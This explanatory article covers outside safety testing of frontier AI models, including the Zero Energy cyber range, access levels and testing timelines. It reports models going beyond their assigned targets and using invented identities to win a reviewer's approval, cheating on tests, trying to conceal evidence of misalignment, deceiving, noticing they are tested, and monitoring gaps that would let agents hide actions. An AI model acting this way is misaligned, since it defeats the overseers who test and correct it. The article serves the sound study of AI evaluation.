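# Outside testing of frontier AI models by government institutes and nonprofits

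## Who tests frontier AI models from outside, and what do they test?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. The companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the developers. The evaluators, which test the models from outside these companies, are government institutes, nonprofits and some commercial firms. There are only a few dozen of these organisations worldwide, according to an estimate by Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

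Most outside testing happens by agreement with the developer. Before release, a model sits on the developer's servers, and outsiders can test it only if the developer gives them access. Testing in this period is called pre-deployment testing. Developers also run their own tests and often report the results in a system card, a document released with the model. As NPR noted, they can give little detail about how they reached those results. What the public learns from an outside test therefore depends a good deal on the terms the evaluator and developer agree on beforehand.

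### One test, from checkpoint to report

In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended computer network. The institute published the results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

AISI and the US security company SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range (a practice network for attacks), which was far longer than the test took to run. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and its builders planted no weaknesses in it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

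Next the evaluator needs a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released the model. In each run, the model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login credentials for the network. It had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems. It got no further instructions, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

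An evaluator who stops at a model's first attempt will often underestimate its abilities. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI's account of its first year, lists the institute's methods: better prompts, different output settings, extra training on the subject of the test, ways around the model's safeguards, and scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it try repeatedly. For Zero Energy, the cyber safeguards were off, so refusals could not hide an ability. Performance can also depend on the budget. When AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on earlier ranges with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance was still rising at that limit. Elicitation can also inflate a score if the evaluator tunes its methods on the same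 tasks it later counts, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks apart.

Evaluators also read transcripts, the records of what the model did in each run, because a success rate does not explain how the model reached its result. AISI reported that both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges. Researchers who investigated a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They said the agents they used had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

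AISI published its results, with a long list of caveats, on 1 December, 18 days after the last day of testing and after the model's release. The network had no human defenders, cloud services or real users, and one standard Windows protection was off. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems from their starting machine, so they began further inside than intended, as Mathur explained in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. All of this made the network easier to attack than many real ones. But AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities, in a blog post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, because more elicitation might have revealed greater abilities. The comparison between the models is the firmest part of the result. AISI could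 not determine from Zero Energy how either Astra model would fare against a company with an alert security team.

### Capabilities, safeguards, alignment and company practices

Zero Energy tested capability, meaning what a model can do. Evaluators focus mostly on fields where misuse could cause large-scale harm, such as cyberattack, biology and chemistry, and they use methods that take different amounts of time and effort. Automated question sets, which another model marks against an expert's rubric, cover many topics quickly, but AISI advises against making strong claims from them alone. Agent tasks such as Zero Energy give the model tools and a goal. In expert red teaming, a specialist probes the model by hand and usually tries each scenario only once. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have existing tools such as internet search, and these studies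 are slow and need careful design. AISI's early plan was to start with automated tests that take a few days and use the more intensive methods, which can take several weeks, only if the first results were worrying or surprising.

Safeguards are measures that keep users from reaching a model's dangerous capabilities, such as trained refusals and filters that block certain requests. To test them, evaluators leave them switched on and try to get past them. AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 combined safeguard assessments with capability benchmarks and cyber ranges, as Digital Watch reported in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual techniques as prompts that bypass safety training, long conversations that gradually wear down a refusal, and unusual notations for chemical compounds. If the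 attacks fail, that shows only that those attackers could not get past the safeguards in the time they had. The Forum concedes that the most dangerous methods may be discovered only after release, when many more people try.

Alignment is the separate question of whether the model acts as its developer and users intend. AISI ran GPT-6 Astra in a closed simulation with a defined set of targets and gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts. The model then proposed an attack on targets outside the assignment. It wrote malicious code for a piece of third-party software and used invented identities to win a human reviewer's approval, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. The result is a finding about capability because the model could do this, and about alignment because it did so without authorisation.

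A particular weakness of alignment tests is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are now so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to see how they act when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who is less pessimistic, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to pursue any long-term goal, though he also finds it very hard to generalize from test results to other settings.

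Some evaluators examine the company instead of the model. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for flaws in the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, as Reuters reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but the nonprofits had not verified the fixes. Testing a model by itself could not have revealed these flaws, because they were in the systems around it. The flaws also matter for internal deployment, the developer's use of a model inside the company, which may start long before the model's public release.

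### The main evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator and takes no part in release decisions, as the UK government set out in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. CAISI was originally called the US AI Safety Institute, and the two institutes began setting up joint testing before they were renamed.

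Among the nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It relies on donations and has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Redwood Research also works on the risk of losing human control. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Transluce studies the behaviour of AI systems and builds tools for analysing it. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Apollo Research, a research lab, specialises in looking for signs of scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's attempts to align or control it.

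Irregular, a commercial firm, tests models' offensive cyber skills. The newest outside testing arrangements began in autumn 2026 and involve the consultancy Accenture and the AI lab Goodfire. Accenture is to assess the developer Anthropic, and it also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its products in other companies.

### Why developers and governments want outside tests

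According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers let outsiders in for three purposes. One is confirmation, in which an evaluator checks the developer's own work by rerunning a test, reviewing its design, or following the reasoning from the results to the claim that the model is safe enough. Transluce's six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests is an example. Transluce stated in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the aim is to find out how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

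Outside evaluators use their own methods, and a conclusion is more robust when different methods agree. AISI and Irregular each compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks they had designed themselves. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite sets concrete security objectives on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on this suite rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Both evaluators found a large improvement, but Astra reached the top of the scale on AISI's Zero Energy, so of the two tests only FrontierCyber can measure further gains.

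The last of the Forum's purposes is supplementation, which means that outside testers provide expertise or extra staff. Few AI companies have deep biosecurity knowledge in-house, and a specialist group can help design tests as well as run them.

The Forum represents developers, and each of these purposes serves the company's own assessment of risk. The Forum hopes that outside checks will build confidence, but it does not list informing the public as a main function, and it lets the developer decide the timing and depth of an assessment.

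In 2023 most tests of advanced models took place inside the companies, and the UK government complained that neither it nor anyone else outside could verify the results. It gave its new institute, AISI, the mission of minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. AISI later said that its testing provides an independent check on companies' claims, helps developers improve their safeguards, advances the science of testing, and helps the government anticipate advances in AI. A state body can also use secret information about weapons and attackers that no private evaluator has.

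Zero Energy is a fair illustration of the preparedness argument and its limits. The result surprised AISI, which had expected no public model to complete the range in 2026. The NCSC nevertheless responded straight away, advising British organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. However, AISI considers the science too young for an outside test to certify that a model is safe.

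### Testing without an invitation

An evaluator can test a public model without asking the developer. This is easiest with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. AISI has tested several, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found that open models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten, as The Decoder reported in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Open models' safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access to the models.

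Testers whom the developer hasn't invited have the same access to a closed model as any customer. That is enough to test the public safeguards or compare products, and AISI has long tested public systems to get a baseline for new ones. But this access comes too late to influence the release, and it doesn't let testers remove the safeguards. AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation, for example, to run Zero Energy on the Astra models without their cyber safeguards.

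### From the 2023 pilots to autumn 2026

Outside testing began informally in early 2023, when a team at the Alignment Research Center, a US nonprofit, tried out OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. That team later became METR. In November 2023 the UK government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and launched AISI, which ran several pre-deployment tests in its first year. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, as Apollo Research noted in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which arose much earlier in development. In mid-September Anthropic announced that Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access to its internal systems. At the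 end of the month six companies, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

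## What are outside evaluators allowed to see?

A developer may let an evaluator test a model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did for Zero Energy. It may also let the evaluator read the model's reasoning, retrain the model or inspect its internal workings, and it may share details of training and safeguards that it keeps from the public. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these choices into access to the model, information about the model, and time. It found that evaluators often see only the model's outputs, get little technical information, and have days rather than weeks for testing. The categories are meant to provide a common vocabulary, partly because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

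### Missed and overestimated abilities

Limited access leads to wrong results. Evaluators can miss a dangerous ability that the model has (a false negative) or overestimate an ability (a false positive).

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 questions about a dangerous experiment, and the model can correctly answer 60 of them. Its developer has trained it to refuse such questions, so it turns down 80, whether or not it knows the answer, and gets about 12 of the remaining 20 right. The evaluator records a score of 12% when the model's real ability is 60%, and anyone who finds a way around the refusals will get the other correct answers too. Now suppose the model never refuses, but finds the answer key in the test files and copies it. It scores 100%, and the evaluator overestimates its ability by 40 points.

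Something close to the first case happened in 2025, when SecureBio tested GPT-5. According to OpenAI's system card, the version with safeguards refused every prompt in SecureBio's agent tests and long-form tasks. SecureBio also tested a helpful-only version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. That version scored 0.825 out of 1 on a long virology design task. In the agent tests, it did substantially better overall than experienced humans, though not on a task that involved automating lab work. With only the safeguarded version, SecureBio would have learned that the refusals held in its tests, but not what the model could do without them.

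Testing only a helpful-only version can also give misleading results. GPT-5's ordinary version rarely refused SecureBio's short-answer and multiple-choice questions, and it scored 53.7% on a set about human pathogens, against 42.9% for the helpful-only version. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a deception test in which the ordinary version reported a false value in 3% of runs and the helpful-only version did so in 93%. An evaluator who had only the helpful-only version would have underestimated GPT-5's knowledge of pathogens and greatly overestimated how often the released model deceives people, so evaluators need both versions to find out what a model can do and how it will behave.

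### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model prompts and reads its outputs. This can be little more than what a customer gets, or the developer can add earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, a switch for the safety filters, and the raw chain of thought, the full reasoning text the model writes before it answers. Black-box tests can show whether the model will do a task when prompted the right way, and whether its refusals hold against the attacks the evaluator tried. The chain of thought helps distinguish refusal from inability. But nobody can try every prompt, so false negatives remain likely. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have also been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

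Grey-box access exposes part of the model's workings, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token. If the model has a 2% chance of giving a particular dangerous answer, an evaluator who asks 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it, but one with log-probabilities can calculate the 2% directly. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on data that the evaluator chooses. Fine-tuning can remove refusals and bring out abilities that prompts failed to reach, so it better shows what a determined attacker could get from the model. It can still miss sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test), and it may cause a false positive if the training teaches the model something it did not know.

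White-box access lets the evaluator study and change the model's activations, which are the internal values it computes as it processes text. The evaluator can also use the model's gradients, which measure how small internal changes would affect the output. With this access, the evaluator can look for knowledge that the model does not reveal in its answers, or for internal signs of lying. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate results, and research on open-weight models has uncovered harmful behaviour that tests of inputs and outputs missed. But when they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box testing on a closed model. White-box testing can also overestimate a model's abilities, because an ability that appears only after someone alters the model's internals may be out of reach for ordinary users.

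### Information about training and safeguards

Evaluators can't settle some questions by studying the model alone, no matter how deep their access is. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of non-public information that help: the training data, how the developer deploys the model, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. If the evaluator knows that the developer left a topic out of the training data, a wrong answer on that topic probably reflects ignorance. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, may show that the model failed a task because the developer told it not to help.

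Charnock and colleagues combined model access and information into three Access Levels, each of which includes everything in the levels below it.

| What the evaluator gets | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) adds | AL3 (white-box) adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Outputs, checkpoints, helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, filter responses | Activations and gradients, more flexible fine-tuning, direct access to the filters |
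| Training data | Topics included and left out, intended behaviour | Nothing more | Detailed contents, how the developer selected them |
| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Tool configurations, settings used when the model runs | Design of the software around the model |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
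| Safeguards | List of measures, design and performance of filters | Nothing more | Filter thresholds, safety training data, staff access rules |

AL1 is likely to catch only obvious problems, so Charnock and colleagues suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models. AL2 suits a model with a significant jump in capability, because the evaluator can test the safeguards harder and check whether the developer's methods support its claims. AL3 is for step changes in capability, or for when the release decision depends on the results. At that level the evaluator can compare the developer's summary with the underlying transcripts, which might reveal that a low score came from a badly run test.

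The names of the levels are a little misleading. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as "minimal information", but it includes the design and performance of the safety filters, which they class elsewhere as substantial disclosure. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers today. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given AISI and CAISI details of their filters, including known vulnerabilities. But no frontier company appears to have gone beyond AL1 on training data. Charnock and colleagues worked from public reports, so they may have missed access that companies gave privately.

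More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with the entire training dataset may still miss a backdoor that would be easier to detect by examining the model's internals. Extra documents are of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read them.

### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

METR's evaluation of GPT-5, published in August 2025, shows how much a developer's answers can add to a test. METR examined whether the model could greatly speed up AI research, mislead researchers or sabotage their work, or copy itself and survive outside human control. METR had three weeks and could read the model's reasoning in some of the tests.

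METR mainly measured GPT-5's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR estimated it at about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 and a half hours. That seemed far too short for any of the dangers METR was considering. But the result could have been a false negative, because GPT-5 might have held back on purpose or OpenAI might have had better tools for getting results out of it.

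METR first looked for sandbagging in GPT-5's written reasoning, using another OpenAI model, o4-mini, to check 789 runs. It found no clear evidence. When people read some of the reasoning, they found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was in a test and changed its approach accordingly. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on. The automated check was therefore useful only if the written reasoning was a fair guide to what the model was doing.

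OpenAI therefore answered what METR called an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about facts that METR couldn't establish from its tests. The system card summarises some of the answers:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought.
- The abilities METR measured were in line with the increase in computing power used for training, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed.
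- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and of no internal tools or elicitation techniques that would drastically improve the model's performance.

Each answer made a particular mistake less likely. If OpenAI had trained the model to hide its intentions, the 789 runs would have been poor evidence that it wasn't sandbagging. If OpenAI's staff had a tool that doubled the model's performance, the estimate of 2 hours 15 minutes would have been too low. METR concluded that none of the dangers was likely, and said the background information made it much more confident than it had been in its earlier pre-deployment evaluations. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists the checklist and the automated review of the model's reasoning as the two advances in method.

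The checklist works only if the developer knows the answers and gives them honestly. METR acknowledged that its tests had no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging and that a capable enough model could have undermined them. It thought this unlikely because faking the results undetected would have required a sudden leap in ability, and OpenAI's information showed no sign of one. Outsiders have less information than METR did because the published report left out the checklist's specific wording, as METR's Lucas Sato confirmed. For models closer to dangerous levels, METR expected to need much more rigorous methods, perhaps including stronger elicitation through fine-tuning. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, that would mean moving from AL1 to AL2.

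### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

Developers gave METR more information in early 2026. For the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought, and explained how they used and monitored AI internally. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, OpenAI updated some of its pilot answers and supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (the name suggests fewer guardrails), the raw chain of thought, reports of internal incidents, and a guide to setting up Codex, its coding software, for outside testing.

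Even so, METR could not get a reliable time horizon, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

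The test had over 100 coding tasks, which take humans from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR scored the cheating in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
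| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting these attempts as failures could make the 11.3-hour figure too low, because the model may have been able to do the tasks even though it took a shortcut. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, as with the model in the earlier example that copied the answer key. Leaving them out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a capable model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time human work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

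Deeper access to the model would not necessarily have solved this. The cheating rate can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the task, so METR may have needed better tasks, and time to rerun them, more than it needed the model's activations.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR therefore had to rely partly on the developer's own measurements for the most important question. This was a weaker position than with GPT-5, when METR had obtained a result itself and OpenAI's answers had supported it.

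The incident reports helped with a different question, whether OpenAI would notice if a model were seriously misaligned. They showed that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and that it had a higher rate of attempts to deceive or to get around restrictions. METR's own tests also showed that the model was well aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR found all this somewhat reassuring because the misbehaviour was fairly open, OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, and OpenAI had avoided training against the chain of thought, which could have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

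That inference is reasonable for a model that misbehaves openly, but much weaker for one that hides its misbehavior. METR said that if a future model shows far fewer of these problems, it may be better aligned, or it may have learned to avoid the monitoring. METR added that evaluators can't determine which from a traditional pre-deployment test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. It also told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

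### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons to be careful about who sees what. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) collected developers' security concerns in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The paper draws on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier AI companies. Google supported the project and has an interest in the subject because it develops frontier models, but the paper states that its views are not necessarily Google's.

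The most serious worry is theft. Someone who obtains a model's weights can run an exact copy without the developer's safeguards. A thief without the weights may still be able to train an imitation on the model's answers to systematic queries, a method called distillation. Knowledge of the training methods and data could help a competitor build a similar model. An attacker who can change the model could remove its safety controls or plant a backdoor. Evaluators can also do harm by accident, for instance by losing their login details or storing a sensitive transcript badly. Charnock and colleagues also mention the commercial concern that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

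The example in the RUSI paper that comes closest to a precedent is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta shared the model with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a strong argument against sending weights to evaluators, but a much weaker one against letting them use a model that stays on the developer's servers. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical and that not all of their examples come from outside evaluations.

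Hurel and colleagues rated the risks of each type of access. The ratings, which they call indicative, are expert judgements. They rated the power to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, and queries and evaluation results as among the least. Even queries carry a medium risk of model theft through distillation, so allowing only black-box access does not remove the danger. Stolen login details and accounts that stay open too long increase the risk at every level of access.

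They propose matching the protection to the level of access. An evaluator who needs to study the weights could work inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment from which the weights can't be exported. For narrower tests, the developer could offer a connection that permits only the agreed work. Accounts should expire automatically, and developers should log what evaluators do. Contracts can require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and report any breach. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest giving evaluators some grey-box and white-box tools through the developer's own servers, or having them work on site.

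These measures answer much of the objection about theft, at least for AL2. It is less clear that they do so for AL3, because some of the technology is still awkward to use. Charnock and colleagues say that privacy-preserving tools need to become more efficient for large computations, and that secure enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Hurel and colleagues also want evaluators to request only the access their test requires. This is sensible when the question is fixed in advance, but harder to apply when an evaluator is looking for unexpected behaviour.

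Developers and evaluators would also have to agree on what the levels mean. Hurel and colleagues borrowed AL1, AL2 and AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but moved the raw chain of thought and the system prompt from AL1 to AL2. A developer that promised "AL1 access" could therefore withhold the reasoning that METR relied on for GPT-5 and still meet Hurel and colleagues' definition.

The remaining objection is that outside access takes staff time. Someone has to set up the secure environment, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, and the people who know how to do this may be busy with the release. Charnock and colleagues propose a dedicated contact person at each developer, and common standards so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every detail. But Hurel and colleagues assign every one of their technical controls to the developer alone, so making access more secure gives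 the developer more work to do before an evaluator can start.

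## How long do evaluators get, and why do their results come late?

Setting up secure access can hold up an outside test before it begins. The evaluator may then have only a few days with the model, and the public may wait weeks more for the report. These delays have different causes, so it makes sense to measure them separately:

- The delay before access runs from the day the developer has a working version of the model to the day the evaluator can first use it.
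- The access window runs from that first day to the end of the evaluator's testing.
- The publication lag runs from the end of testing to the public report.

The delay before access is the hardest to measure, because developers rarely disclose when a model first worked well enough for their own staff to use. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had used similarly capable models internally 60 days before the release. METR guessed that number before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. OpenAI later gave METR confidential information that let it judge this with more confidence, but the true figure isn't public.

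Published dates sometimes show how long before launch an evaluator received its first checkpoint. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects these dates from developers and evaluators. By these dates, METR got its first checkpoint 28 days before launch for GPT-5 and nine days before for o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. AISI got Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. Developers can start earlier. OpenAI let red-teamers use versions of GPT-4o from different stages of training from early March 2024, more than two months before the launch on 13 May.

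### Documented access windows

The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for miclchen's list, people spot-checked and corrected it, and miclchen asks readers to check the original documents. The testing windows for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 match Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards for those models, and the window for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max matches METR's report. Charnock and colleagues confirm the window for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Figures attributed to miclchen in the last column of the table are based on quotations in the list. The weekday counts include the first and last day and are approximate where the source gives only a number of days or weeks.

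| Model | Evaluator | Documented window | Weekdays | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days, 3 to 9 September | 5 | miclchen, quoting METR |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | About 5 | miclchen, quoting OpenAI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work in one week | About 5 | miclchen, quoting METR |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 | miclchen, quoting both |
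| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks | 15 to 17 | miclchen, quoting METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI | Less than a week | 5 or fewer | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | About 10 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days from 13 November | About 6 | miclchen, quoting Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days | 3 | Anthropic |
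| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days, 2 to 9 April | 6 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | AISI | 4 days of testing, 10 to 13 November | 4 | AISI |

Many evaluators never disclose how long they had, and their windows may be longer or shorter than these. METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the model versions and documents METR received, but not the dates. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives no duration for CAISI's biology tests. The figures also measure slightly different things. OpenAI's and METR's figures for the same test of o3 and o4-mini differ by about a week, and AISI's three days for Claude Opus 4.6 are days of testing, so AISI may have had access for longer.

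A large team can also do more with each day of access. Microsoft had more than 70 experts testing GPT-5 over several weeks, according to miclchen, who notes that Microsoft is not an independent evaluator because it is OpenAI's largest investor. No nonprofit in the table has disclosed an effort on that scale.

The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure but says only that this much time is "often necessary" for substantially novel systems. None of the windows in the table clearly reaches 20 business days, and AISI's three days with Claude Opus 4.6 were 15% of that. The first four rows predate the EU code of July 2025, so comparing them with it is a little unfair. A short window also matters less for small updates. METR considered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an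 incremental improvement on GPT-5, so it was arguably not a substantially novel system in AEF-1's sense.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can run existing tests, try basic prompts and attacks, and get a rough idea of what the model can do. They usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one to the model, build special software for it or rerun the tests that failed. A short window therefore raises the risk of a false negative and leaves evaluators less sure of the results they do get.

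### Six days to act on GPT-5

GPT-5 had the longest window in the table, but METR shared preliminary results only six days before the model's release. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared those results on 1 August, according to miclchen. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR published its report the same day, according to the list in its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

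OpenAI received METR's preliminary results on Friday 1 August, six days before the launch, which left three full working days in between. The findings were reassuring, so OpenAI did not have to act on them. If they had been worrying, it could have postponed the launch. But it could hardly have retrained the model or built a new safeguard and had METR check the result in that time, since the first test had taken three weeks. The interval was even shorter for o1-preview, which OpenAI launched on 12 September 2024, three days after METR finished testing.

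The GPT-5 dates also show why the definition of the window matters. There are exactly 20 weekdays from 10 July to 6 August, so if METR could use the model until the day before launch, it had as long as the EU code recommends. miclchen notes that whether it could can't be determined from public information. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that increased access and progress in evaluation science had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models. GPT-5's evaluation was therefore closer to the best case of its time than to the normal one.

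### Why Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research began testing Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic in January 2026, receiving an early checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, 12 days after the first checkpoint arrived. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its actual testing time was shorter.

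Apollo's preliminary tests found no instances of egregious misalignment, but the model often stated that it thought it was in a test, which undermined the result. Suppose a model has the chance to deceive its user in 100 test runs and is honest in all of them, but writes in 60 that the situation looks like a test. Those 60 runs show how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested. The other 40 are better evidence, though the model may have suspected a test without writing so.

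Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop. It therefore decided not to give a formal assessment. In a summary it co-wrote and endorsed for Anthropic's system card, Apollo said the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6". Anthropic called the results inconclusive and said it was still interested in working with Apollo.

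AISI did report findings on the same model after three working days. It asked a narrower question, whether Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company, and found no instance of this in its tasks. AISI also found that the model mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of two earlier Claude models. Yet when AISI showed the model two conversations and asked which was the test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models. Anthropic's own investigation also found that the model was often aware of being evaluated without saying so.

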